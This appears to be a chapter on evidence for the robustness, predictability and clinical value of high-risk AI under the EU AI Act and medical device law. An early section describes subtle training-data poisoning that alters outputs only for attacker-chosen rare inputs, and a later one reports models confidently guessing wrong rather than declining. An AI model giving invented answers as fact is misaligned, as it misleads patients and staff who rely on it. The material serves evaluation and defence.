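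Adversarial testing can support a narrow claim about a system at the time of the test. For example, the provider of a court's research tool might report that five experienced testers who knew all its safeguards spent two weeks trying to make version 3 misquote a judgment and failed. The provider could not conclude from this that the tool resists manipulation in general, and it would have to repeat the test after an update. Some attack will probably succeed eventually, so the provider should also limit the damage an attack can do. Letting the tool read the case file but not alter it or send messages makes it safer regardless of the test results.

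### Corrupted training data

Crude tampering with training data makes a model less accurate, and a test on separately collected, trusted data should reveal this. Subtler tampering changes the model's output only for inputs with a rare feature that the attacker chose. The model passes ordinary tests because the test data does not contain that feature.

The evidence therefore has to come mostly from the history of the data. The provider can record the source of each data set and who had permission to change it, and use digital fingerprints to detect later alterations. It can also train the model with and without a doubtful source and compare the results.

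CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), the draft European standard on cybersecurity for high-risk AI, covers tampering with training data and pre-trained components. Its stated scope includes objective criteria for deciding whether a protective measure is adequate, which providers need. The public enquiry ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026.

### Designing for failure

Since no test covers everything, Article 15(4) mentions backups and fail-safe plans. The simplest backup is a second system. If two triage tools each miss 3% of critically ill patients and their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.09% of those patients. But if both were trained on the same records, they may miss the same patients, and the figure could be as high as 3%. The provider has to test the tools together to measure how many patients both miss.

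A system can also try to recognise unfamiliar inputs and hand them to a person. One method is to compare the answers of several copies of a model. If they disagree about a case, it may be unlike anything in the training data. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, pairs of copies of a large image classifier disagreed on 6% of ordinary photographs and on 25% of photographs with unusual settings and viewpoints. Disagreement is a useful warning, but it misses many errors. The copies were only 52% accurate on the unusual photographs, which implies that two copies typically agreed on a wrong answer for more than a fifth of them.

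Refusing to answer makes a system look more accurate, so the provider should report how often the system refuses. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 scans. If it refuses the 100 scans least like its training data, and these include 30 of the errors, its error rate on the rest falls from 5% to 2.2%. A radiologist must then read the 100 refused scans, and if most of them come from one group of patients, that group waits longer. After the hospital buys a new scanner, the system might refuse 600 scans instead of 100. The provider should therefore measure refusals in its stress tests and find out beforehand how many cases the staff can take over.

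## How can a developer show that a system is predictable?

A system that withstands stress tests can still behave in ways its users do not expect. The AI Act requires the provider to state in advance how accurate the system will be and when it is likely to fail. To do this, the provider needs to know whether the same input gives the same output, whether similar inputs give similar outputs, and whether anyone can tell in advance which cases will go wrong. Each needs its own test. For example, software that reads scans usually gives the same scan the same score every time, but this does not help a doctor decide which scores to distrust.

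### The same input twice

Language models are less repeatable. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one, usually with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same question should get the same answer every time.

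Language models often give different responses to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab described an experiment in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, but each token depends on the earlier ones, so a harmless difference can lead to larger ones.

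Rounding can cause an AI system to answer the same question differently. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the additions, so an answer can depend on how busy the server is. Providers sometimes fix the random seed, a number that makes a computer's random choices repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this does not solve the problem, because the seed controls the random choice of tokens and not the rounding.

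Rounding matters mainly when the choice between tokens is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. A system that answers yes or no in a single token will therefore vary mostly in borderline cases. Rounding is more likely to affect models that write out long chains of reasoning, because they choose thousands of tokens before they reach an answer.

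Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For the least stable model, accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. Much of that variation comes from the small size of the test, in which each problem is worth more than 3 points. On 500 easier problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps more digits, the variation almost disappeared.

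Engineers can also remove the variation by making the order of the additions independent of the number of requests. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a separate trial with a smaller model, the change slowed the work from 26 seconds to 42. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a newer method, LLM-42, that enforces identical output only for the requests that need it, so the others run at nearly full speed. A provider that runs its own model can therefore have repeatable outputs if it accepts some delay, but one that rents access to a model depends on what the supplier offers.

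The Act requires consistent performance, not identical outputs, so a provider may also accept some variation and measure it. It should run each test case several times, at busy and quiet hours, and report how often the decision changes. Differences in wording matter less, since 80 different texts may all recommend the same thing. If 59 runs of one case all give the same decision, the calculation used for rare errors lets the provider say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs of that case would give a different decision.

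### Similar inputs, and repeatable mistakes

To test whether similar inputs give similar outputs, the provider takes real cases and rewords each one in several ways without changing its meaning. One nurse may write "no fever" and another "afebrile". The provider also makes small changes that should alter the answer, such as replacing "no fever" with "fever", because a system that doesn't use the note at all would pass the first test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs a similar test on systems that choose between fixed options. It reorders the options, swaps their labels or turns a yes-or-no question into its negative, and measures whether the system's probabilities stay consistent.

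An average score can hide how predictable a system is. Suppose two systems are tested on ten versions of each case, and both are right 90% of the time. The first gets nine cases in ten right in every version and the tenth wrong in every version. The second gets every case right in nine of its ten versions. The first system is much easier to work with, because users can learn which cases to avoid. A stricter measure, which counts a case as correct only if the system succeeds on all ten versions, gives the first system 90% and the second 0%.

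*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tests models on slightly different versions of the same instruction, using a strict measure that counts a success only if the model follows every version. For instructions about the number of words in an answer, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 96% on the ordinary measure and 88% on the strict one, while the smaller Qwen3-32B scored 83% and 40%. If each version had failed independently, the strict scores would have been about 66% and 16%, so the failures were partly concentrated in particular instructions. The smaller model was still far from dependable. Newer models have replaced both, but the measure is just as useful for them.

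Systems that work with numbers need the same kind of test near their threshold. If the triage tool flags a patient at 38.5 °C but not at 38.4 °C, an ordinary thermometer's error can change who sees a doctor first. No threshold can avoid this entirely, but the provider can vary each reading within its measurement error and report the share of patients whose flag changes.

A system can pass these tests and still be wrong. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 83% of people found the word "loll" in a word puzzle, while the language models missed it 98% of the time. More runs would have repeated the mistake. The common practice of asking a model several times and taking the majority answer has the same weakness, because it removes random errors but not systematic ones.

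### Calibration

If a system gives probabilities, they can warn users which answers are doubtful, provided the numbers mean what they seem to. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a calibrated tool gives an 80% chance of needing intensive care, about 80% will need it. To check this, the provider groups test cases by stated probability and counts what happened, as in this invented example:

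| Stated probability | Patients | Expected to need intensive care | Actually needed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 52 (5%) |
| 20% | 500 | 100 | 96 (19%) |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 84 (42%) |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 60 (60%) |

The low probabilities are about right, but the high ones are too high. The gap of 20 patients in the last row is five standard deviations, too large to be plausibly explained by chance. The tool still ranks patients in the right order, so the problem does not lower its AUC. The provider can often fix the probabilities without retraining the model, by using separate data to adjust the scores, for example from 80% to 60%. Banks check predicted default rates in much the same way.

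Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If 5% of arrivals are critically ill, a tool that gives everyone a probability of 5% is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it can't distinguish the critically ill from everyone else. Errors for different groups can also cancel out. Among patients given a 20% risk, the true figure might be 15% for younger patients and 30% for older ones. The provider therefore needs a separate table for each group it makes claims about.

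### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a list of possible answers instead of one. The provider chooses how often the list may leave out the correct answer. For example, if software suggests why a patient is short of breath from a fixed set of diagnoses, the provider might accept lists that leave out the correct diagnosis 5% of the time.

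1. The provider takes 999 patients with known diagnoses whose data it did not use for training.
2. For each patient, it calculates a score of how badly the model did: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. If the model gave the correct diagnosis 0.7, the score is 0.3.
3. It sorts the 999 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 950th as the cutoff, because 0.95 × (999 + 1) = 950. Suppose this is 0.93.
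4. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis whose score would be at most 0.93, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 7%.

If the model gives a patient a 60% probability of pneumonia, 30% of heart failure, 8% of a blood clot in the lung and 2% of asthma, the list contains the first three. If it gives a 97% probability of pneumonia, the list contains only pneumonia. The list is therefore longer when the diagnosis is less certain.

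If the new patient comes from the same population as the 999, that patient's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. The list misses the correct diagnosis only if the score is among the 50 largest, which has a probability of 50/1,000, or 5%. Ties can only lower this probability. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or uncalibrated. A poor model produces longer lists, though, so the provider should report their length as well as the error rate.

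But the 5% is an average over new patients and over the possible choices of the 999. With one particular set of 999, the long-run error rate will usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%. The rate can differ much more between groups of patients. If 90% of patients are under 75 and the lists miss 4% of their diagnoses, the lists can miss 14% of older patients' diagnoses and still meet the overall target, since 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 5%. The provider can solve this by setting a separate cutoff for each group, if it has enough data. A group needs at least 19 cases for a 5% target, and many more for a stable cutoff.

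No version of the method can guarantee a 5% risk of error for an individual patient without strong extra assumptions. The 5% also does not apply specifically to short lists, which doctors are most likely to act on. For example, lists with a single diagnosis may be wrong 8% of the time if longer lists are wrong less often.

The argument also fails under distribution shift, because the new patients no longer come from the same population. If a new scanner makes the model worse, perhaps 12% of scores will exceed the old cutoff. The software's lists will look the same as before, so the provider will notice the problem only when it has enough new cases with confirmed diagnoses. The provider can correct for shifts whose nature it knows, such as a higher share of older patients. The method is harder to apply to a system that writes summaries, because nobody can list every possible summary.

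### Do errors fall where people expect them?

Many systems give no usable probabilities, so users judge where errors are likely by how difficult a task seems to them. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested this approach in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). The models generally did better on tasks that people found easier, but at every level of difficulty they made errors that people did not reliably notice. The larger and more heavily tuned models also avoided fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers more often. Those models are now obsolete, and later studies of whether human difficulty is a good guide have had mixed results.

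*The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, found that models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all the human judges had missed, so how hard people find a puzzle is a poor guide to where such a model will fail. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which looked at the grading of short school answers, found that agreement among human graders did not reliably predict how well language models agreed with them. One reason may be that children's spelling causes more trouble for a model than for a teacher.

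Models are not much better judges of their own weaknesses. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), several models rated the difficulty of graduate economics questions without solving them. They recognised the very hardest questions, but their ratings of the rest hardly matched how often they answered correctly. Adding a misleading detail lowered the share of correct answers by about 13 percentage points on average, with the largest drop on questions the models had rated as easy.

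A more promising approach predicts failures from what a task demands. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues used a language model to rate tasks on 18 scales, such as how much knowledge or reasoning they require. They compared these ratings with the results of 15 language models on 63 tasks, and used the pattern to predict whether a model would succeed on each new question. The predictions were better than those of standard machine learning methods, especially for unfamiliar tasks. This could help a provider anticipate failures in uses it has not tested, but the ratings describe general abilities and may not capture a local problem, such as one hospital's abbreviations.

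A provider can also test directly whether users can foresee a system's errors. Before running a triage tool on 5,000 old cases, the provider could ask nurses to mark the 500 they think the tool is most likely to get wrong. If the tool makes 100 errors, marking cases at random would catch about 10 of them. If the nurses catch 60, the instructions for use can rely on their judgement, but if they catch 12, they have done little better than chance, and a general warning to be careful with difficult cases would be almost useless.

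### Guessing instead of declining

The simplest way to make a system's errors foreseeable is to have it indicate when it has no answer. Many tests reward language models for guessing instead, because they give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. Under this scoring, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. If the test deducts one point for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. If it deducts nine points, the chance must be above 90%.

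Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* penalises wrong answers but not refusals. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions on subjects that include health and law. The company publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. This rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have declined to answer.

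The autumn 2026 results differ widely. At the highest effort setting, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported in October that Google's models had the lowest rates among leading models. The table compares four models. Some of its figures are calculated from Artificial Analysis' published scores, and the last column leaves out partly correct answers.

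| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% |

The last column matters most to someone who has just received an answer. Claude Fable 5.2 guesses a little more readily than Claude Opus 5.5, but its answers are wrong less often because it can answer more questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon's answers are the most dependable, but it leaves about half the questions without a full answer. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and who handles the questions the model declines.

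The result also depends on the settings. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% with medium reasoning effort and 11% with high effort. The questions are also about general facts, whereas a high-risk system usually works from a patient's or applicant's file. The provider should therefore test the finished product, for instance by removing the decisive document from 200 files and counting how often the system still gives a confident answer.

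### When the underlying model changes

Predictability is also harder to show when a provider builds on another company's general-purpose model, because the supplier can replace or adjust that model, sometimes without notice and under the same product name. After such a change, the provider's test results are for a version of the system that is no longer in use.

A model that is better overall can be worse for a particular use. Between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, accuracy rose by 10 points, but the hallucination rate nearly tripled. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a test of software questions because it more often omitted key facts. In the other direction, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on an older version of the AA-Omniscience test. Hospital staff who had learned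 how often to expect a guess would have had to relearn it with each change of model.

A model can behave differently from one host to another even when its maker has not changed it. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) tested 103 hosted versions of open models and found that 24 scored statistically significantly lower than a copy the company ran itself. Hosts may store a model's numbers with fewer digits to save money, limit the length of its answers, or introduce bugs.

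A supplier's figures cannot replace testing. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% within about three hours. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of about 50% for the same model, but used a different test and a different definition of hallucination. A provider could not use any of these numbers to determine how often the model invents a symptom in a patient summary.

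The provider should keep a fixed set of private test cases, rerun it regularly and compare the answers case by case. Suppose the old model handled 900 of 1,000 cases correctly and the new one handles 920. The new model may have corrected 70 errors and introduced 50 new ones in cases where staff have learned to trust the system. If outputs normally vary between runs, the provider also has to know by how much, or it cannot tell whether a difference comes from a changed model or a busy server. When outputs are repeatable, any difference means that something has changed.

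Some suppliers offer dated versions that they promise not to alter, and a provider can ask for a contract that requires notice of changes and time to retest. These measures only postpone the problem, because suppliers eventually retire old versions. Whether switching to the next version legally requires a new conformity assessment is a separate question. A provider can keep full control by running an open model on its own servers, but it must then fix security flaws itself and retest whenever it adopts a newer model.

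## What can the evidence show in medicine?

A medical AI system can give correct and repeatable answers without helping patients. Medicine has good methods for finding out whether a system helps, because doctors follow patients over time and researchers have long experience with trials. However, EU law rarely requires developers to use these methods.

### Which medical AI is high-risk

The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) covers most medical software, and a parallel regulation (IVDR) covers tests on samples such as blood. The MDR divides devices into four risk classes, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III (highest). Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It belongs in class IIb if such a decision could lead to surgery or a serious decline in someone's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

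Manufacturers can assess most class I devices themselves, but need a notified body to assess devices in class IIa and above. The AI Act's product route makes AI high-risk only if it needs this outside assessment, as most AI that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients does. The European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that the Act builds on the risk classification in product law and does not change it. So if the EU moves a type of software down to class I, that software usually stops being high-risk by this route, without any amendment to the AI Act.

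Hospitals can also build devices for their own use under Article 5(5) of the MDR. No notified body checks these devices, so they are probably not high-risk by the product route, even if a commercial product that does the same job is.

Annex III of the AI Act also lists some healthcare uses as high-risk, whether or not the software is a medical device. They include emergency patient triage, the assessment of emergency calls, and decisions on who is eligible for public healthcare services. A general-purpose chatbot is usually neither a medical device nor a listed system if its maker does not intend it for medical use. In that case, the maker does not have to provide clinical evidence for its answers, even though many people ask chatbots about their symptoms.

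### Clinical evaluation and the AI Act's tests

Article 61 of the MDR requires a manufacturer to carry out a clinical evaluation, which means planning, collecting and assessing clinical data to show that the device is safe, performs as intended and has benefits that outweigh its risks. For software, official guidance from 2020 divides this into three steps. The manufacturer of a program that measures lung nodules on scans, for example, has to show that nodule size is a sign of cancer, that the program measures nodules correctly, and that its measurements are clinically useful in the patients it is meant for. Published research may be enough to show the link with cancer, and a test set may be enough to show that the measurements are correct. Clinical usefulness is harder to show without data from actual care.

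The AI Act has no equivalent of clinical evaluation. The certification company Kiwa explains in *AIB 2025-1 MDCG 2025-6* that device law requires tests of clinical performance and safety, and that the AI Act adds requirements on accuracy, robustness, transparency and effects on fundamental rights. A product can meet one set of requirements and fail the other. The nodule program might be 97% accurate but find only nodules that radiologists already see. It would then satisfy a requirement for accuracy without showing any benefit. Another program might clearly improve care in a trial, but its maker may be unable to show that the training data represented patients in the countries where it is sold.

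The main guidance on combining the two laws is the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which brings together national device authorities, wrote it with the AI Board, its counterpart for the AI Act. Manufacturers can use one quality management system for both laws, in addition to the combined technical file and assessment. The guidance is not binding, and its start dates are outdated because it predates the 2026 amendment.

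### The plan to take devices out of the AI Act

The AI Act and device law may never apply to medical devices in this combination. On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of device law, COM(2025) 1023, that would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the Act would then no longer apply to them directly, including its requirements for risk management, data and accuracy, and its duties for deployers. The Commission could add AI requirements to device law "where needed", taking the AI Act's requirements into account. It argues that applying both laws at once could create overlaps and stifle innovation.

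The proposal would also require less clinical evidence and less checking by notified bodies. Some software would move to a lower risk class. More manufacturers could rely on non-clinical data alone, and more kinds of data would count as clinical. For many medium-risk devices, a notified body would read the technical file of only one representative product. Certificates would normally not expire, although notified bodies would still review them periodically.

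The industry argues for the change on the grounds that device law already covers most of what is needed. The German industry association BVMed points to the MDR's requirements for safety, quality and performance, its notified bodies and its monitoring after release, and warns against duplicate and conflicting duties. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports that during the talks on the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament supported moving AI requirements into sector laws, while the Council wanted to keep both laws in parallel. Medical devices stayed in Section A, so the reform of device law gives the industry another chance to have them removed.

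The opponents say little would replace the AI Act's requirements. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) examined 12 EU product laws and found no AI-specific requirements in 11 of them. It concludes that taking these sectors out of the AI Act would amount to deregulation. This is somewhat overstated for medicine, because the MDR already requires software to be repeatable, reliable and fit for its intended use. But the MDR does not require, for example, representative training data or automatic logs. Both sides have a financial interest in the outcome, because manufacturers would save money and the TÜV companies earn fees from assessing products.

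The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026), which has less to gain financially, objects that device law has no concept of a deployer. Hospitals' duties to arrange human oversight, control input data and report incidents would therefore disappear if the AI Act stopped applying to medical devices. The association also objects that requirements the Commission must only "take into account" could end up weaker. It wants the AI Act's requirements either left in place or transferred in full to the MDR, and it wants devices to stay under the Act until the replacement rules apply.

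That last condition is sensible even for those who agree with the industry about overlap. MedTech Europe (2026) asks for "timely inclusion of AI requirements", and according to the consultant Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, it has complained that the drafting is not legally clear enough. The proposal also still requires notified bodies to meet the AI Act's standards of competence in AI, but they would have few specific AI requirements to assess until the Commission acted.

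The proposal is not yet law, and the two institutions that must agree on it have moved in its direction:

- **Parliament's health committee** has approved revisions that largely retain the Commission's proposal with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Given Parliament's earlier support for putting AI requirements into sector laws, it will probably accept the move to Section B in some form. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027.
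- **The Council** adopted its position, called a general approach, on 8 December 2026. In June, a progress report, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), had recorded that several member states supported limiting the AI Act for devices, while some wanted to add to the Commission's powers to set AI requirements.

In *Medizinprodukte*, a press release from the same day, the German testing companies' association TÜV-Verband welcomed parts of the Council's position but warned of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and lower AI safety requirements. This suggests that the Council also wants to loosen the link to the AI Act, although the final rules depend on negotiations with Parliament. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*, which covers the proposal because EU device law applies in Northern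 Ireland, gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected adoption date. The AI Act's duties for devices begin more than a year later, so manufacturers may never have to meet them in their present form.

Under the reform, emergency triage software that is not a medical device would remain subject to the full AI Act because Annex III lists it. If the same kind of software is a medical device, the proposal's preamble suggests that only a few provisions of the Act would apply. The software that doctors rely on more directly could therefore be subject to fewer requirements under the Act, unless the Commission fills the gap.

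### Accuracy on old records

Whichever law applies, a hospital needs to know how much a given study can show. In a retrospective study, the cheapest kind, the developer runs the system on old records and compares its answers with diagnoses that doctors have since confirmed. This can show that the system distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones in those records, and it is a good way to reject bad systems early.

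Even a correct result is easy to misread because, as in the earlier screening example, alarms become less reliable as the disease becomes rarer. The table shows how large this effect can be when a hospital uses a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 10,000 people.

| | 10% are ill | 1% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 900 | 990 |
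| Share of alarms that are correct | 50% | 8% |

Statisticians call the share of alarms that are correct the positive predictive value. With sensitivity *a*, specificity *b* and a share *p* of people who are ill, it is

*ap* / (*ap* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*))

For half of the alarms to be correct when 1% of people are ill, the specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.1%. The system is correct much more often when it raises no alarm. Of the 8,920 people in the second column who get no alarm, only 10 are ill.

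Developers often include extra ill patients in a test because they would otherwise need a very large sample. This is reasonable, but the share of alarms that are correct in such a test does not apply to ordinary care, so the provider should recalculate it for the setting where the system will be used. Sensitivity and specificity may also change, because obvious cancers and perfectly healthy people are easier to classify than the many doubtful cases seen in a clinic.

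A system can also learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from two US institutions. About 34% of the images from one showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. Networks could tell almost perfectly which institution an image came from, which helps predict pneumonia in that data but not elsewhere. The AUC for detecting pneumonia was 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.82 on images from a third.

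### External validation and the Epic sepsis model

External validation tests a finished system on patients from places not involved in its development. A well-known failure involved a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The US company Epic supplied the model with its electronic health record software, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. Epic itself reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

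In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was only 0.63. At the hospital's alarm threshold, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alarms were correct. The model found just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, the group it could have helped most.

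Results from a single hospital were enough to refute the assumption that Epic's figures would hold everywhere, but they are weak evidence of how the model performed at other hospitals. Epic disputed the choice of threshold and the definition of sepsis. It has since revised the model, so the hospital's results do not describe the current product.

Later work at the same university suggests one reason such a model can look better than it is. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues found that the Epic model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted its predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than guessing, when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture.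 Doctors order that test when they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions may have been based on signs of that suspicion in the records.

A provider can avoid this mistake by choosing a point at which a prediction would still be useful and deleting all data recorded after it. External validation alone does not require this step. If a second hospital records its doctors' suspicions in the same way, the system will appear to perform equally well there, but its predictions will still give no one new information.

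### Prospective studies

In a prospective study, researchers plan the measurements first and then follow new patients. They can run the software without showing its answers to staff, to test whether it works on live data. If they let staff use it instead, they also see what happens when clinics are busy, rooms are badly lit and internet connections fail.

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease in 11 Thai clinics. The system had been highly accurate on earlier test images. In the clinics, it rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too low in quality, often because nurses took the photographs in poor light. Some patients then had to travel to another clinic, even when a nurse saw no sign of disease in the image. Accuracy figures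 for only the accepted images would leave out both the rejections and the extra travel.

A large prospective study can also compare results with and without the software. *Nationwide Real-World Implementation of AI for Cancer Detection in Population-Based Mammography Screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 463,094 women through breast screening in Germany. Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not call back more women for further tests. But the radiologists chose when to use the software, so some of the gap could come from differences between the images they read with it and those they read without it. The researchers adjusted for the differences they knew about, but unknown differences could still have affected the result.

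### The MASAI trial

A randomised trial solves this problem because chance determines who gets the software. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

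The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Some of these are cancers that the radiologists missed, so the trial could detect harm that would not show up in the number of cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
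| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the AI procedure no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they could. The main result therefore supports the claim that the procedure is not much worse than two radiologists. It does not establish that AI prevents interval cancers, although the higher sensitivity suggests it might.

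The AI procedure also required 44% fewer readings by radiologists while keeping safety roughly constant. This is a substantial benefit in countries that are short of radiologists.

The extra 76 cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. Of these, 53 were invasive and 23 were early growths that had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some would have caused illness later, so finding them early may save lives, but the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Others might never have caused any harm, and treating them would hurt the women. These harmless cancers also raise the measured sensitivity, because they count as successes.

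MASAI is still much stronger evidence than most medical AI has. It tested the software and the radiologists together, in ordinary screening, against the procedure the software would replace. Its result applies most directly to experienced radiologists working with the trial's version of the software in Sweden's screening programme. Recruitment began in 2021, and manufacturers have updated their products since then. The trial also could not show whether radiologists lose skill over many years of using AI.

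The MASAI figures also show why a useful screening system needs very high specificity. Fewer than 1% of the women screened had cancer, but about 30% of those called back in the AI group did. If the specificity had been 90%, about 6% of the women called back would have had cancer.

### Language models on exams and with patients

Developers of language models often report scores on questions from medical licensing exams. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how meaningful such scores are by replacing the correct answer in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked that this was now the right choice. On 68 such questions, accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for the best of the six models and by about 38 for the worst. A model that had worked out the answer should have noticed that it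 was missing. The drop shows that the models' scores depended heavily on the format. It does not prove that the models merely recognised familiar answers, because the new option may also be harder for people.

Patients describe their symptoms differently from exam questions. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this difference in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever method they would normally use at home.

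| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People given a model did no better than the control group on either task. Some left out important symptoms, and others did not use a correct suggestion from the model. Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar terms, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

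The participants acted out a written scenario, and people with real symptoms may describe them better or take more care. All three models are also obsolete. Newer ones may ask better questions, but a higher exam score would not show that they do. Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well real users would do. A developer of a symptom checker therefore has to test it with members of the public.

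A model that does well alone can also fail to help doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to use their usual reference sources with or without GPT-4. On written cases, the doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. However, the researchers had already selected and written up the relevant facts for each case, so this result does not show that hospitals should leave out the doctors.

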